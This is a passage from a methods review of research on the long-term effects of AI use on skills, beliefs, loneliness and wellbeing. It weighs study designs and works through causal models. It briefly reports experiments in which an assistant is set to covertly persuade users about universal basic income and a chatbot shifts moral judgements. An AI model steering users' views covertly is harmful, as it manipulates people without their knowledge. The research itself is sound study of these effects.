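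Giving assistants to people who don't use them would directly measure the effect of starting, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming scarce. The Pew survey still found many non-users, but they are likely to become less like everyone else over time. A trial that begins today would also need years to produce long-standing users, whereas researchers can study existing ones now with deactivation experiments. Randomly withdrawing an assistant from people whose earlier use was also randomised would help separate the effects of starting and stopping.

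### National bans and outages

Italy's data protection authority created a natural experiment when it blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. The block lasted about four weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used it to study 88,022 software developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They compared changes in Italy with changes in France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. Because developers did not choose when to lose access, this design avoids the self-selection that complicates studies of people adopting AI.

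During the ban on ChatGPT, a measure of code contributions fell by 6.4% and developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, reviews, discussions and reports of problems rose by 9.6%. Bonabi and colleagues interpret the use of new languages as acquiring skills. But a developer with ChatGPT can submit code in a language they barely understand, so the drop may mean only that developers could no longer do this. Measuring skill would have required testing how developers perform unaided.

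Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban using data on over 36,000 developers and got a different result for beginners. They compared four working days before the ban with four during it, using Austria, France and Spain as controls. Less experienced developers in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised productivity most among the less experienced. The two studies used different measures and comparison countries. Bonabi and colleagues' longer study is more informative about sustained effects, because four days is a short time in a software project and the effect Kreitmeir and Raschky found had shrunk by the third day.

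Both studies cover everyone on GitHub in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, remained available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians used virtual private networks to get round the ban. Bonabi and colleagues judged that such workarounds were unlikely to have changed their results much. Because the studies include only one country with a ban, anything else that affected Italian developers that April could also distort the comparison, no matter how many developers are in the data. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, so the studies could not measure the effects of losing it after years of use.

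Outages have so far produced weaker evidence about people. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of the global ChatGPT outage in December 2024. The posts describe how some users reacted, but people who barely noticed the outage had little reason to post.

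## Experiments on unaided skill and on beliefs

Experiments on skill test what people can do unaided, which the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban didn't test in developers. Researchers randomly assign some people to practise a task with an assistant, then take it away and test everyone on a similar task, immediately and sometimes again after a delay.

Let S₁(a) be a person's score just after practice and S₂(a) their score after the delay, where a is 1 for practice with the assistant and 0 for practice without it. The immediate effect is E[S₁(1)] − E[S₁(0)] and the delayed effect is E[S₂(1)] − E[S₂(0)]. The two can differ a lot, because someone who has just done a dozen problems without the assistant is warmed up, and that advantage may be gone by the next morning.

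An assistant can lower unaided scores by keeping people from learning a skill, as when a trainee never learns to debug, or by causing them to lose one they already have, as when a programmer forgets how. A short experiment can detect a failure to learn, because people can learn something in an hour. Losing a skill usually takes months with little practice, so to detect it researchers have to start with people who have the skill and follow them for much longer.

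### Practising with the answers at hand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The assistant group solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

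Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the assistant. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 25% of the control group but only 3% of the assisted group, which left more weak performers among the assisted. The second experiment replaced the rule with a test taken beforehand. The assisted group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, a gap of 6 points instead of 16, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the assisted group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

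The evidence for lower performance is therefore more consistent than the evidence for lower persistence. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the lower performance, because people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just solved problems by themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they had practised more. The assisted group may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues warn that such effects could build up over months or years, but they tested people only within minutes, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

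In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. The trial was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This fits the number of errors programmers ran into during the tasks, a median of three without the assistant and one with it.

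The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 programmers without it failed to finish the second task and everyone with it succeeded. The size of the learning loss is uncertain because the sample was small. The estimate was 0.74 standard deviations, with an implied 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. In an early pilot, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so even after a stricter warning, so the researchers switched to a platform where they could record screens. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which require less from the user than a chat assistant does, to impair learning more, but they didn't test one.

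### Doctors who already had the skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the software was on some days and off others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

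This is evidence about losing a skill, in real work and with consequences for patients, but the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Let Y₁ be detection in the first period and Y₂ detection in the second, with Y₂(1) for doctors exposed to AI and Y₂(0) for the same doctors without that exposure. The observed change is

E[Y₂(1)] − E[Y₁] = (E[Y₂(1)] − E[Y₂(0)]) + (E[Y₂(0)] − E[Y₁])

The first bracket is the effect of AI and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. All four centres adopted AI, so the study cannot separate the two.

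The second bracket was probably not zero. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and the records gave no reason for the examination in 40% of unaided cases, up from 35%. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms and still found lower detection (odds ratio 0.69), but the adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

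The examinations with AI also raise doubts, because they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than unaided examinations in the same months but a lower rate than unaided examinations before AI was introduced. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, detection would be lower both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at unaided examinations. The figures are compatible with both explanations.

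Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of unaided skill among doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Among experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the interval for the adjusted change includes a fall to about 23%.

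This trial had no comparison group either. For the less experienced doctors, the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, long enough for ordinary improvement to hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured unaided detection, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Access to AI might make doctors less attentive without harming their skill, in which case detection would recover once the AI was removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. A stronger study would randomise when each centre starts using AI and measure unaided detection at all of them throughout.

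### Practising with explanations and examples

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn. The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some students to use any AI tool and forbade it for the rest. On a supervised test without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

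Only 68% of the students with access to AI used it, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger, about 10 points if access made no difference to the others. Access hardly changed the quality of the first essays. But when everyone wrote another essay unaided a week later, the students who had had access wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. During the first session they had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They also broke the rules more often on the first test, although Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

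An earlier version of the paper, written by Contractor and Reyes in March 2026 and posted on a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference site, reports a gain of 0.25 standard deviations from off-the-shelf ChatGPT. It describes the same experiment, so it isn't separate evidence. The share of the gain that remained after a week is about 110% in the March version and 76% in the July version. The March figure compares effects in standard deviations, and the July figure uses percentage points. The delayed test was longer, and average scores on longer tests usually vary less between people, so the same gap in points amounts to more standard deviations.

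In one experiment in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025), 2,238 people took a short lesson on professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter alone, some practised with an AI tool that revised it instantly, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter unaided. People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, both immediately and the next day, when 87% returned. The AI group had typed about a quarter as much while practising. They also reported learning no more than the others, another sign that people's own judgements are a poor substitute for a test.

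GPT-4o rated the letters on the principles that the lesson taught and the AI tool applied, which may have favoured people who imitated the tool's style. Human judges also preferred letters by people who had practised with AI, but by a smaller margin. Those letters won 54% of their comparisons, against 50% for letters by people who had practised alone. In another experiment, GPT-4o gave higher ratings to writing by people who had practised with AI than to writing by people who had received feedback from professional editors, while human judges saw no difference.

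### Why the results differ

The table gives the immediate effect of assistance on unaided performance in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that people who had used AI did worse.

| Experiment | What people practised | Immediate effect | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | Fractions | −0.42 | None |
| Liu and colleagues, second | Fractions | −0.19 | None |
| Liu and colleagues, third | Reading comprehension | −0.42 | None |
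| Shen and Tamkin | A new programming library | −0.74 | None |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studying a topic and writing about it | +0.27 | Most of the gain left after a week |
| Lira | Cover letters | +0.38 | +0.41 after a day |

The tasks could explain much of the disagreement. An assistant takes away some practice and adds some information, so its effect depends on how much each helps with the task. Practice helps with fractions, and the assistant added little information because the control group also saw the correct solution after each mistake. For cover letters, people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised, so losing some practice would have done the assisted group little harm. In a further experiment with 2,003 people, Lira found that just seeing a letter written by AI helped as much as practising with the tool, which suggests that the benefit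 came from having a good example. This explanation fits the results, but it was formed after seeing them, and none of these experiments tested it by varying only the task.

How people use AI may also matter. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the assisted group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Shen and Tamkin sorted their assisted programmers into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were 24% to 39% in the three patterns with heavy reliance on AI and 65% to 86% in the three with more questions and explanations, although each pattern had only two to seven people. Among the Middlebury students, the test gains lasted for those who mainly had AI explain things. Those who had it do the writing produced slightly better essays at first, but that advantage disappeared without AI.

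In all three studies, people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in results may reflect differences between the people themselves. The fraction experiment provides a clear sign of this. Thirty-seven people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Neither group had help from AI, so the gap most likely arose because people who were better at fractions saw no need for it. A pretest had found no significant difference between the groups, but it consisted of only three easy problems. To test whether it matters how people use an assistant, researchers could randomly assign them one that gives only hints or one that gives full answers.

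Differences in how people used AI also don't easily explain the poor result with the programming library. Shen and Tamkin could review the screens of 25 assisted programmers. Of these, 21 asked for at least one explanation, yet the group still learned less.

The studies also differed in their tests and incentives. Contractor and Reyes used multiple-choice questions about facts and concepts, which reading helps people answer, whereas Liu and colleagues had people solve problems. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of score, while Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers and Lira offered rewards for good letters. If assistance mainly makes people less willing to try, its effect should be largest when nothing depends on the result. Neither study that found harm included a delayed test, so it's unclear whether those losses would have lasted as long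 as the gains did.

### Belief changes after one conversation

Experiments on beliefs have included a follow-up more often than experiments on unaided skill. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to a passage by the researchers quoted by Nieman Lab. In September 2026, they added correction files to the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), and its description now gives 2,044 people in the primary analyses.

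Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked for about nine minutes on average with a model that tried to persuade them on a political issue. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate change remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted participants again in September 2026 and found that about 14% of AI's effect remained, while the effect of expert human persuaders was no longer detectable. In one of the paper's experiments, which measured charity donations, they detected no effect of either AI or professional canvassers on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

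Chatbots can also shift people's moral judgements. In a small experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued that participants should judge certain acts more leniently. Their judgements became more lenient and were still so two weeks later, while ratings in the control condition stayed about the same.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because people seldom meet detailed evidence against such a theory, or arguments that would later restore their belief in it. News and friends, by contrast, regularly influence political opinions in both directions. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, participants and length of follow-up.

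### Persistence and accumulation

Persistence is how much of one conversation's effect remains later, and accumulation is how much each additional conversation adds to that effect. Measuring persistence isn't enough to determine accumulation, because a second conversation may not have the same effect as the first.

Suppose that a conversation moves an opinion by b points and that a share r of this remains when the next one takes place. If every conversation adds another b points, the total effect after n conversations is

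b(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

which approaches b/(1 − r). With invented numbers, say that b is 10 points and that 40% of the effect remains after four weeks. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about 80% remains after one week, and weekly conversations would eventually move the opinion by 49 points. But if the user has already heard the assistant's best arguments, later conversations might only restore what had faded, and the total would never exceed 10 points. If the user gets tired of being pushed, it could be lower still. A trial of one conversation with a four-week follow-up would give the same result in all three cases.

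Even if an effect fades within three days, someone who talks to the assistant every evening may never return to their original opinion.

Researchers could measure how effects accumulate by randomly assigning people to one, four or twelve conversations and surveying everyone the same number of days after their last conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that belief in AI consciousness rose more after a month of sessions than after a single session, but they did not keep the delay before the survey equal.

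*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion during ordinary use of an assistant. The assistant was supposed to argue for or against universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it the chance. Over eight weeks this had little effect on people's views, whereas a single conversation openly about the subject moved them by 0.36 standard deviations.

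This is weak evidence against accumulation because people were exposed to little persuasion. They had about 18 conversations in which the assistant could have brought up basic income, and it did so in only 11% of these. It argued its side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person, and never did so with 56% of people. Basic income also came up only in passing in the covert conversations, so they differed from the open one in more than number. The experiment therefore suggests that occasional covert persuasion is weak, but it doesn't show what eight weeks of direct argument would do.

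*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on more regular exposure, from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves. It includes more than 30,000 conversational turns and ratings of persuasion after each session, so researchers can examine whether people report less change after the fourth conversation than after the first.

Repeated conversations could also affect how well people judge new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The final sample was 67 people, after 28 of the 105 recruits dropped out and 10 more were excluded for failing attention checks.

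The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points. But on new items shown immediately afterwards, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term.

The judgements people made at the start of each session measure a lasting effect better, because they came two weeks after the last conversation with the chatbot. Accuracy on these fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no change. The clear decline appeared only right after a conversation. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been tired then or still relying on the chatbot.

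MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* states that some people got worse the more they used chatbots. Everyone in the study had the same three sessions, so it can't show that more use caused a greater decline. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't rule out that people did worse in the last session because they were bored or the items were harder. Harder items could equally have hidden some learning.

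## Following users for months without assigning their use

The chatbot trials described so far assigned use for eight weeks at most. To cover longer periods, researchers run panel studies, which survey the same people several times and let them use AI as they like. A panel can follow a year of ordinary use with a few surveys. But because people choose their own use, the confounding in Nora's year affects panels too.

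### The cross-lagged model

The usual analysis of a panel asks whether use now predicts loneliness later among people who are equally lonely now. It also asks the reverse, whether loneliness now predicts later use among people who currently use chatbots equally. Let Lₜ and Uₜ be a person's loneliness and chatbot use at survey t. The cross-lagged model is a pair of regressions:

Lₜ₊₁ = a₁ + bLₜ + cUₜ + e₁

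Uₜ₊₁ = a₂ + dUₜ + fLₜ + e₂

The coefficients b and d measure how far people keep their places relative to one another from one survey to the next, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ are errors. The cross-lagged coefficients are c and f. When both variables are measured in standard deviations, c = 0.05 means that if one of two equally lonely people uses chatbots one standard deviation more, that person's predicted loneliness at the next survey is 0.05 standard deviations higher than the other's.

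Including Lₜ addresses the simplest objection, that lonely people use chatbots more and tend to stay lonely. Both c and f can be positive, so the model allows loneliness and use to increase each other. The sizes of c and f also depend on how accurately the surveys measure each variable, so the larger one isn't necessarily the dominant cause.

### Stable differences between people

Suppose two people both score 45 on a loneliness scale in March, and only one of them talks to a chatbot every night. If chronically lonely people use chatbots more, the nightly user is more likely to be a usually lonelier person having a good month, and the other a usually less lonely person having a bad one. By July both have drifted back towards their usual levels, and the nightly user is lonelier even if the chatbot did nothing.

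A simple case shows how large this error can be. Let r be the share of the variation in loneliness scores that comes from lasting differences between people, the rest being passing moods and measurement noise unrelated to use. Let ρ be the correlation between use and lasting loneliness. If use has no effect at all, the cross-lagged coefficient in standard deviations is still

c = ρ√r(1 − r) / (1 − ρ²r)

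With ρ = 0.3, this gives 0.11 when half the variation is lasting (r = 0.5) and 0.03 when nine-tenths of it is.

Random intercepts address this by giving each person their own usual level. The model splits the loneliness of person i at survey t into three parts:

Lᵢₜ = mₜ + Bᵢ + lᵢₜ

where mₜ is the average for everyone at that survey, Bᵢ is how far this person usually is from the average, and lᵢₜ is how far they are from their own usual level at the time. It splits use in the same way, then fits the two lagged equations to the deviations. The coefficient c now describes whether people who have used a chatbot more than they usually do are later lonelier than they usually are. A steady influence such as temperament drops out. The standard version needs at least three surveys, because two can't distinguish a person's usual level from a temporary change that has lasted.

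Random intercepts remove long-established effects of use along with stable confounders, which is a drawback for studying cumulative effects. If someone used a chatbot every night for two years before the first survey and has been consistently lonelier as a result, the model includes that loneliness in Bᵢ, the person's usual level.

### Loneliness and social chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, at four-month intervals. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially since the last survey, for example for regular conversation, companionship or advice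 on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% reported doing so.

People who reported more emotional isolation on a single question later used chatbots socially more often, and more social use also predicted more isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

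In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the discrepancy by saying that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change. Measurement could also produce the discrepancy, because a single question usually has a lower r than a broader scale. In the simple case above, a spurious link would therefore be clearer on the isolation question than on the connection measure. This measurement explanation matters only to the extent that the estimates rest on differences between people. Folk and Dunn describe their results as increases in use predicting increases in loneliness, and four surveys are enough to fit random intercepts. The discrepancy could also be due to chance, since the analyses were exploratory.

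The researchers accounted for major life events, such as moving house, becoming a parent or going through a breakup. Breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use. A confounder has to affect both, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link between them. An illness in the family or trouble at work still could, if the surveys didn't ask about them.

Folk and Dunn conclude that chatbot use "may, over time, exacerbate feelings of loneliness" and urge caution about strong conclusions. The article by the Association for Psychological Science states that increased use "led to" increased isolation, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

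### Companion use and wellbeing

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed US users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about 12 months apart. Its analysis differs from the usual cross-lagged model because it also includes use at the second survey. Leaving out the other terms, the equation for wellbeing W is

W₂ = a + bW₁ + cU₁ + gU₂ + e

The researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had been using chatbots. They fitted the model separately for how intensively people used the app, how much they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it.

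For intensity of use, c was −0.03 and not significant (p = 0.509). The researchers multiplied the association between earlier and later use by g to get an indirect association, which was also −0.03 but significant (p = 0.025). They interpret this as evidence that earlier use leads to continued use, which is linked to lower wellbeing. The direct and indirect parts add up to about −0.06 standard deviations, roughly what the ordinary cross-lagged equation would estimate.

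The weak point is g, because U₂ and W₂ come from the same survey. Someone who fell out with a close friend in the tenth month might be unhappier by the twelfth and also talk to characters more. That would make g negative even if the app did no harm. The equation for later use also leaves out earlier wellbeing, so it does not test whether unhappy people went on to use the app more.

The evidence that chatbots displaced human contact has the same problem. People who used the app more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.15). But only the second survey measured time spent in person, so the data can't show that anyone was spending less time with others than at the first.

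The researchers describe these results as consistent with displacement. They acknowledge that two surveys cannot fully capture how use and wellbeing affect each other.

### Predicting problematic use

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults from the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues one year after it ended. Participants completed a ten-item scale of problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. The trial had recorded four motives for using AI: escape, social contact, entertainment and practical help. All four predicted higher scores a year later.

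Nobody measured problematic use at the start, so the analysis has no equivalent of bLₜ. A person who already had trouble controlling their use in August 2024 would probably have reported strong motives then and a high problematic-use score in August 2025, so the motives may have accompanied the problem from the beginning. Of the characteristics Suh and colleagues examined, including age, gender, mental-health status, loneliness and impulsivity, only age was reliably associated with problematic use.

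They also report that using AI for emotional purposes accounted for most of the link between motives and problematic use, and that frequency of use accounted for much less. This may be partly because the questions overlap. The scale they adapted counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, which is close to what they mean by emotional use. They propose motives as an early warning signal, which is a claim about prediction, but their account of what the association "operates through" also suggests a mechanism.

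The follow-up recorded each participant's group in the original trial. Of those followed up, 69 had been assigned to emotional and social conversations and 45 to carry on as usual. Comparing the two groups' scores would give a randomised estimate of the effect, a year later, of five weeks of these conversations, if dropout did not distort it. With so few people, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

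### Anthropic's survey and usage records

Most of these panels rely on people's own reports of how much they use AI. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) instead paired survey answers with records of use, and concluded that wellbeing was generally tied more strongly to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September.

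The Chinese-language press report *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (凤凰网, 2026) says that life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships stayed about the same among the 624 over those six months, but self-rated capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Another press account, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), reports that capability fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, three times the average fall. 凤凰网 gives the same figure for a single item about building new skills and knowledge.

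How much people used Claude was unrelated to the fall, and those whose use grew reported slightly higher capability than before. 凤凰网 takes this to mean that use did not cause the fall, but an observational study can't establish that. Someone who gets a more demanding job may use Claude more and also feel more capable, which could hide a harmful effect of use. The fall doesn't show that Claude did any harm either, because the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use it. The six months also ended when many young Americans were starting courses or jobs. Anthropic acknowledges both the timing and the limits of observational evidence.

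The finding that approach matters more than amount also rests on an uneven comparison. Anthropic measured approach by asking people how deliberate and controlled their use was, but measured amount from usage logs. The answers about approach had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge and 0.29 with relationships, while the correlations for amount were close to zero. People who rate themselves generously on one question tend to do so on others, which raises the correlation between two self-ratings but not between a self-rating and a usage log. The logs covered 28 days of Claude use, which may be a poor guide to someone's overall AI use. If logged use had a correlation of 0.5 with total use over the year, a true correlation of 0.2 between total use and wellbeing would typically appear as 0.1.

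The capability score may not track unaided skill either. In interviews, 25% of people aged 18 to 24 said that AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported a loss rated their capability no lower than others did, perhaps because they were rating what they could do with Claude available.

### Who was still answering

| Panel | People at the start | People at the end | Share remaining | Period |
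|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 answered at least one survey | 979 answered all four | 46% | 12 months |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 1,182 | 439 | 37% | About 12 months |
| Suh and colleagues | 149 had finished the trial | 114 | 77% | 12 months |
| Anthropic | 2,192 | 624 | 28% | 6 months |

Another 466 people in Folk and Dunn's panel answered three surveys, so about two-thirds of the panel answered at least three. The high figure for Suh and colleagues excludes people who had already quit the original trial.

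Most of the loss in the Character.AI panel occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site that had recruited them, and the researchers could not contact them. Of the roughly 480 who remained active, about 92% answered again. Leaving Prolific may have little to do with chatbots, but the people who returned differed from those who didn't. The odds of returning were 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in wellbeing at the start, and 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use.

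The researchers used a Heckman correction to account for unrecorded reasons for staying in the study that also affect people's answers. The correction first models each person's chance of returning, then adds a term calculated from that chance to the equations for later use and wellbeing. In practice, this works best with a variable that affects who returns but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific could be that variable, since it strongly predicted who came back, but it's a questionable choice if people who do many paid surveys at home also tend to see less of other people.

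Anthropic's survey found the fall in capability among the same 624 people at both times, so a change in who answered did not cause it. It is less certain that the wider group also declined, because an average rise of just 0.04 points among the other 1,568 people would have meant no fall overall.

### What the coefficients leave out

A cross-lagged coefficient describes one step, from use at one survey to loneliness at the next. The effect of a sustained pattern of use can be much larger. Suppose that c is a true effect and that the model is otherwise right. If someone keeps their use one unit higher over n intervals, the difference in loneliness at the end is

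c(1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹)

With invented values of c = 0.05 and b = 0.7, the difference after three four-month intervals is 0.11, about twice c. If the higher use continued indefinitely, the difference would approach 0.17. Someone who reads 0.05 as the effect of a year's use would therefore underestimate that effect.

This sum also assumes that c and b stay the same and that earlier use affects later loneliness only through loneliness at the next survey. If Nora's friends stopped calling in the spring but this did not make her lonelier until the winter, the model could miss that part of the effect. Coefficients also depend on the time between surveys, so a 4-month coefficient from one panel is not comparable with a 12-month coefficient from another.

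Confounders that change between surveys are harder to handle. If Nora's mother falls ill just before the May survey, Nora may start using the chatbot more right away but not feel lonelier until the summer. Adjusting for her loneliness in May doesn't help, because it hasn't risen yet. Random intercepts don't help either, because they adjust only for stable differences between people. Researchers can record such changes at every survey, but adding them to a single regression brings back the problem of June loneliness, which g-methods address.

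### Using the results for description and prediction

These faults matter much less if the aim is to predict who will be lonely. A counselling service deciding which chatbot users to contact needs to know who is likely to be lonelier in four months, whether or not the chatbot is responsible. Stable differences between people help with that prediction, so there is little reason to remove them with random intercepts. The model should then be tested on people whose data were not used to fit it. A warning signal derived from 114 people, such as the one Suh and colleagues propose, needs that test before anyone relies on it.

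Panels can also reveal problems that a causal analysis has to handle. In the study by Folk and Dunn, loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures, so a comparison of heavy and light users that ignores earlier loneliness is likely to be confounded. If use also increases isolation, as their single question suggests, then loneliness and chatbot use affect each other over time, and ordinary regression can't handle this treatment-confounder feedback.

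## How g-methods adjust for causes that change over time

G-methods are easiest to follow in an example that can be worked through by hand, such as this invented two-month study of 2,000 chatbot users. A coin toss assigns half of them to heavy use in month 1 and half to light use. After month 1, half of the heavy users are lonely, compared with a fifth of the light users. In month 2, people choose how much to use the chatbot, and 80% of those who are lonely use it heavily, compared with 30% of the rest. A person's final loneliness score is 30, plus 20 if they were lonely after month 1, plus 2 if they were a heavy user in month 2.

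| Month 1 | Lonely after month 1 | Month 2 | People | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | Heavy | 400 | 52 |
| Heavy | Yes | Light | 100 | 50 |
| Heavy | No | Heavy | 150 | 32 |
| Heavy | No | Light | 350 | 30 |
| Light | Yes | Heavy | 160 | 52 |
| Light | Yes | Light | 40 | 50 |
| Light | No | Heavy | 240 | 32 |
| Light | No | Light | 560 | 30 |

If everyone used the chatbot heavily in both months, 50% would be lonely after month 1, and the average final score would be 30 + 20 × 0.5 + 2 = 42. If everyone used it lightly in both, 20% would be lonely and the average would be 30 + 20 × 0.2 = 34. Heavy use in both months therefore adds 8 points. Month 2 contributes 2 points, and month 1 contributes 6, because heavy use raises the share of lonely people by 30 percentage points and being lonely adds 20 points to the score. A researcher who has the table but doesn't know the rules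 behind it needs a method that gives 8.

### Two wrong answers

The obvious comparison, between the 550 people who were heavy users in both months and the 600 who were light users in both, overstates the effect. The groups average 46.5 and 31.3, and the difference of 15.2 is almost twice the true effect. The error arises because lonely people mostly chose heavy use in month 2. As a result, 73% of the always-heavy group had been lonely after month 1, compared with 50% of all heavy users in month 1. In the never-heavy group the figure was 7%, compared with 20% of all light users in month 1.

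Comparing people who were equally lonely after month 1 removes this error but creates another. Among lonely people, the always-heavy group scored 52 and the never-heavy group 50. Among the rest, the scores were 32 and 30. Both differences are 2 points, which is the effect of heavy use in month 2 alone. The comparison misses the 6 points from heavy use in month 1, because that use raised final scores only by making people lonely.

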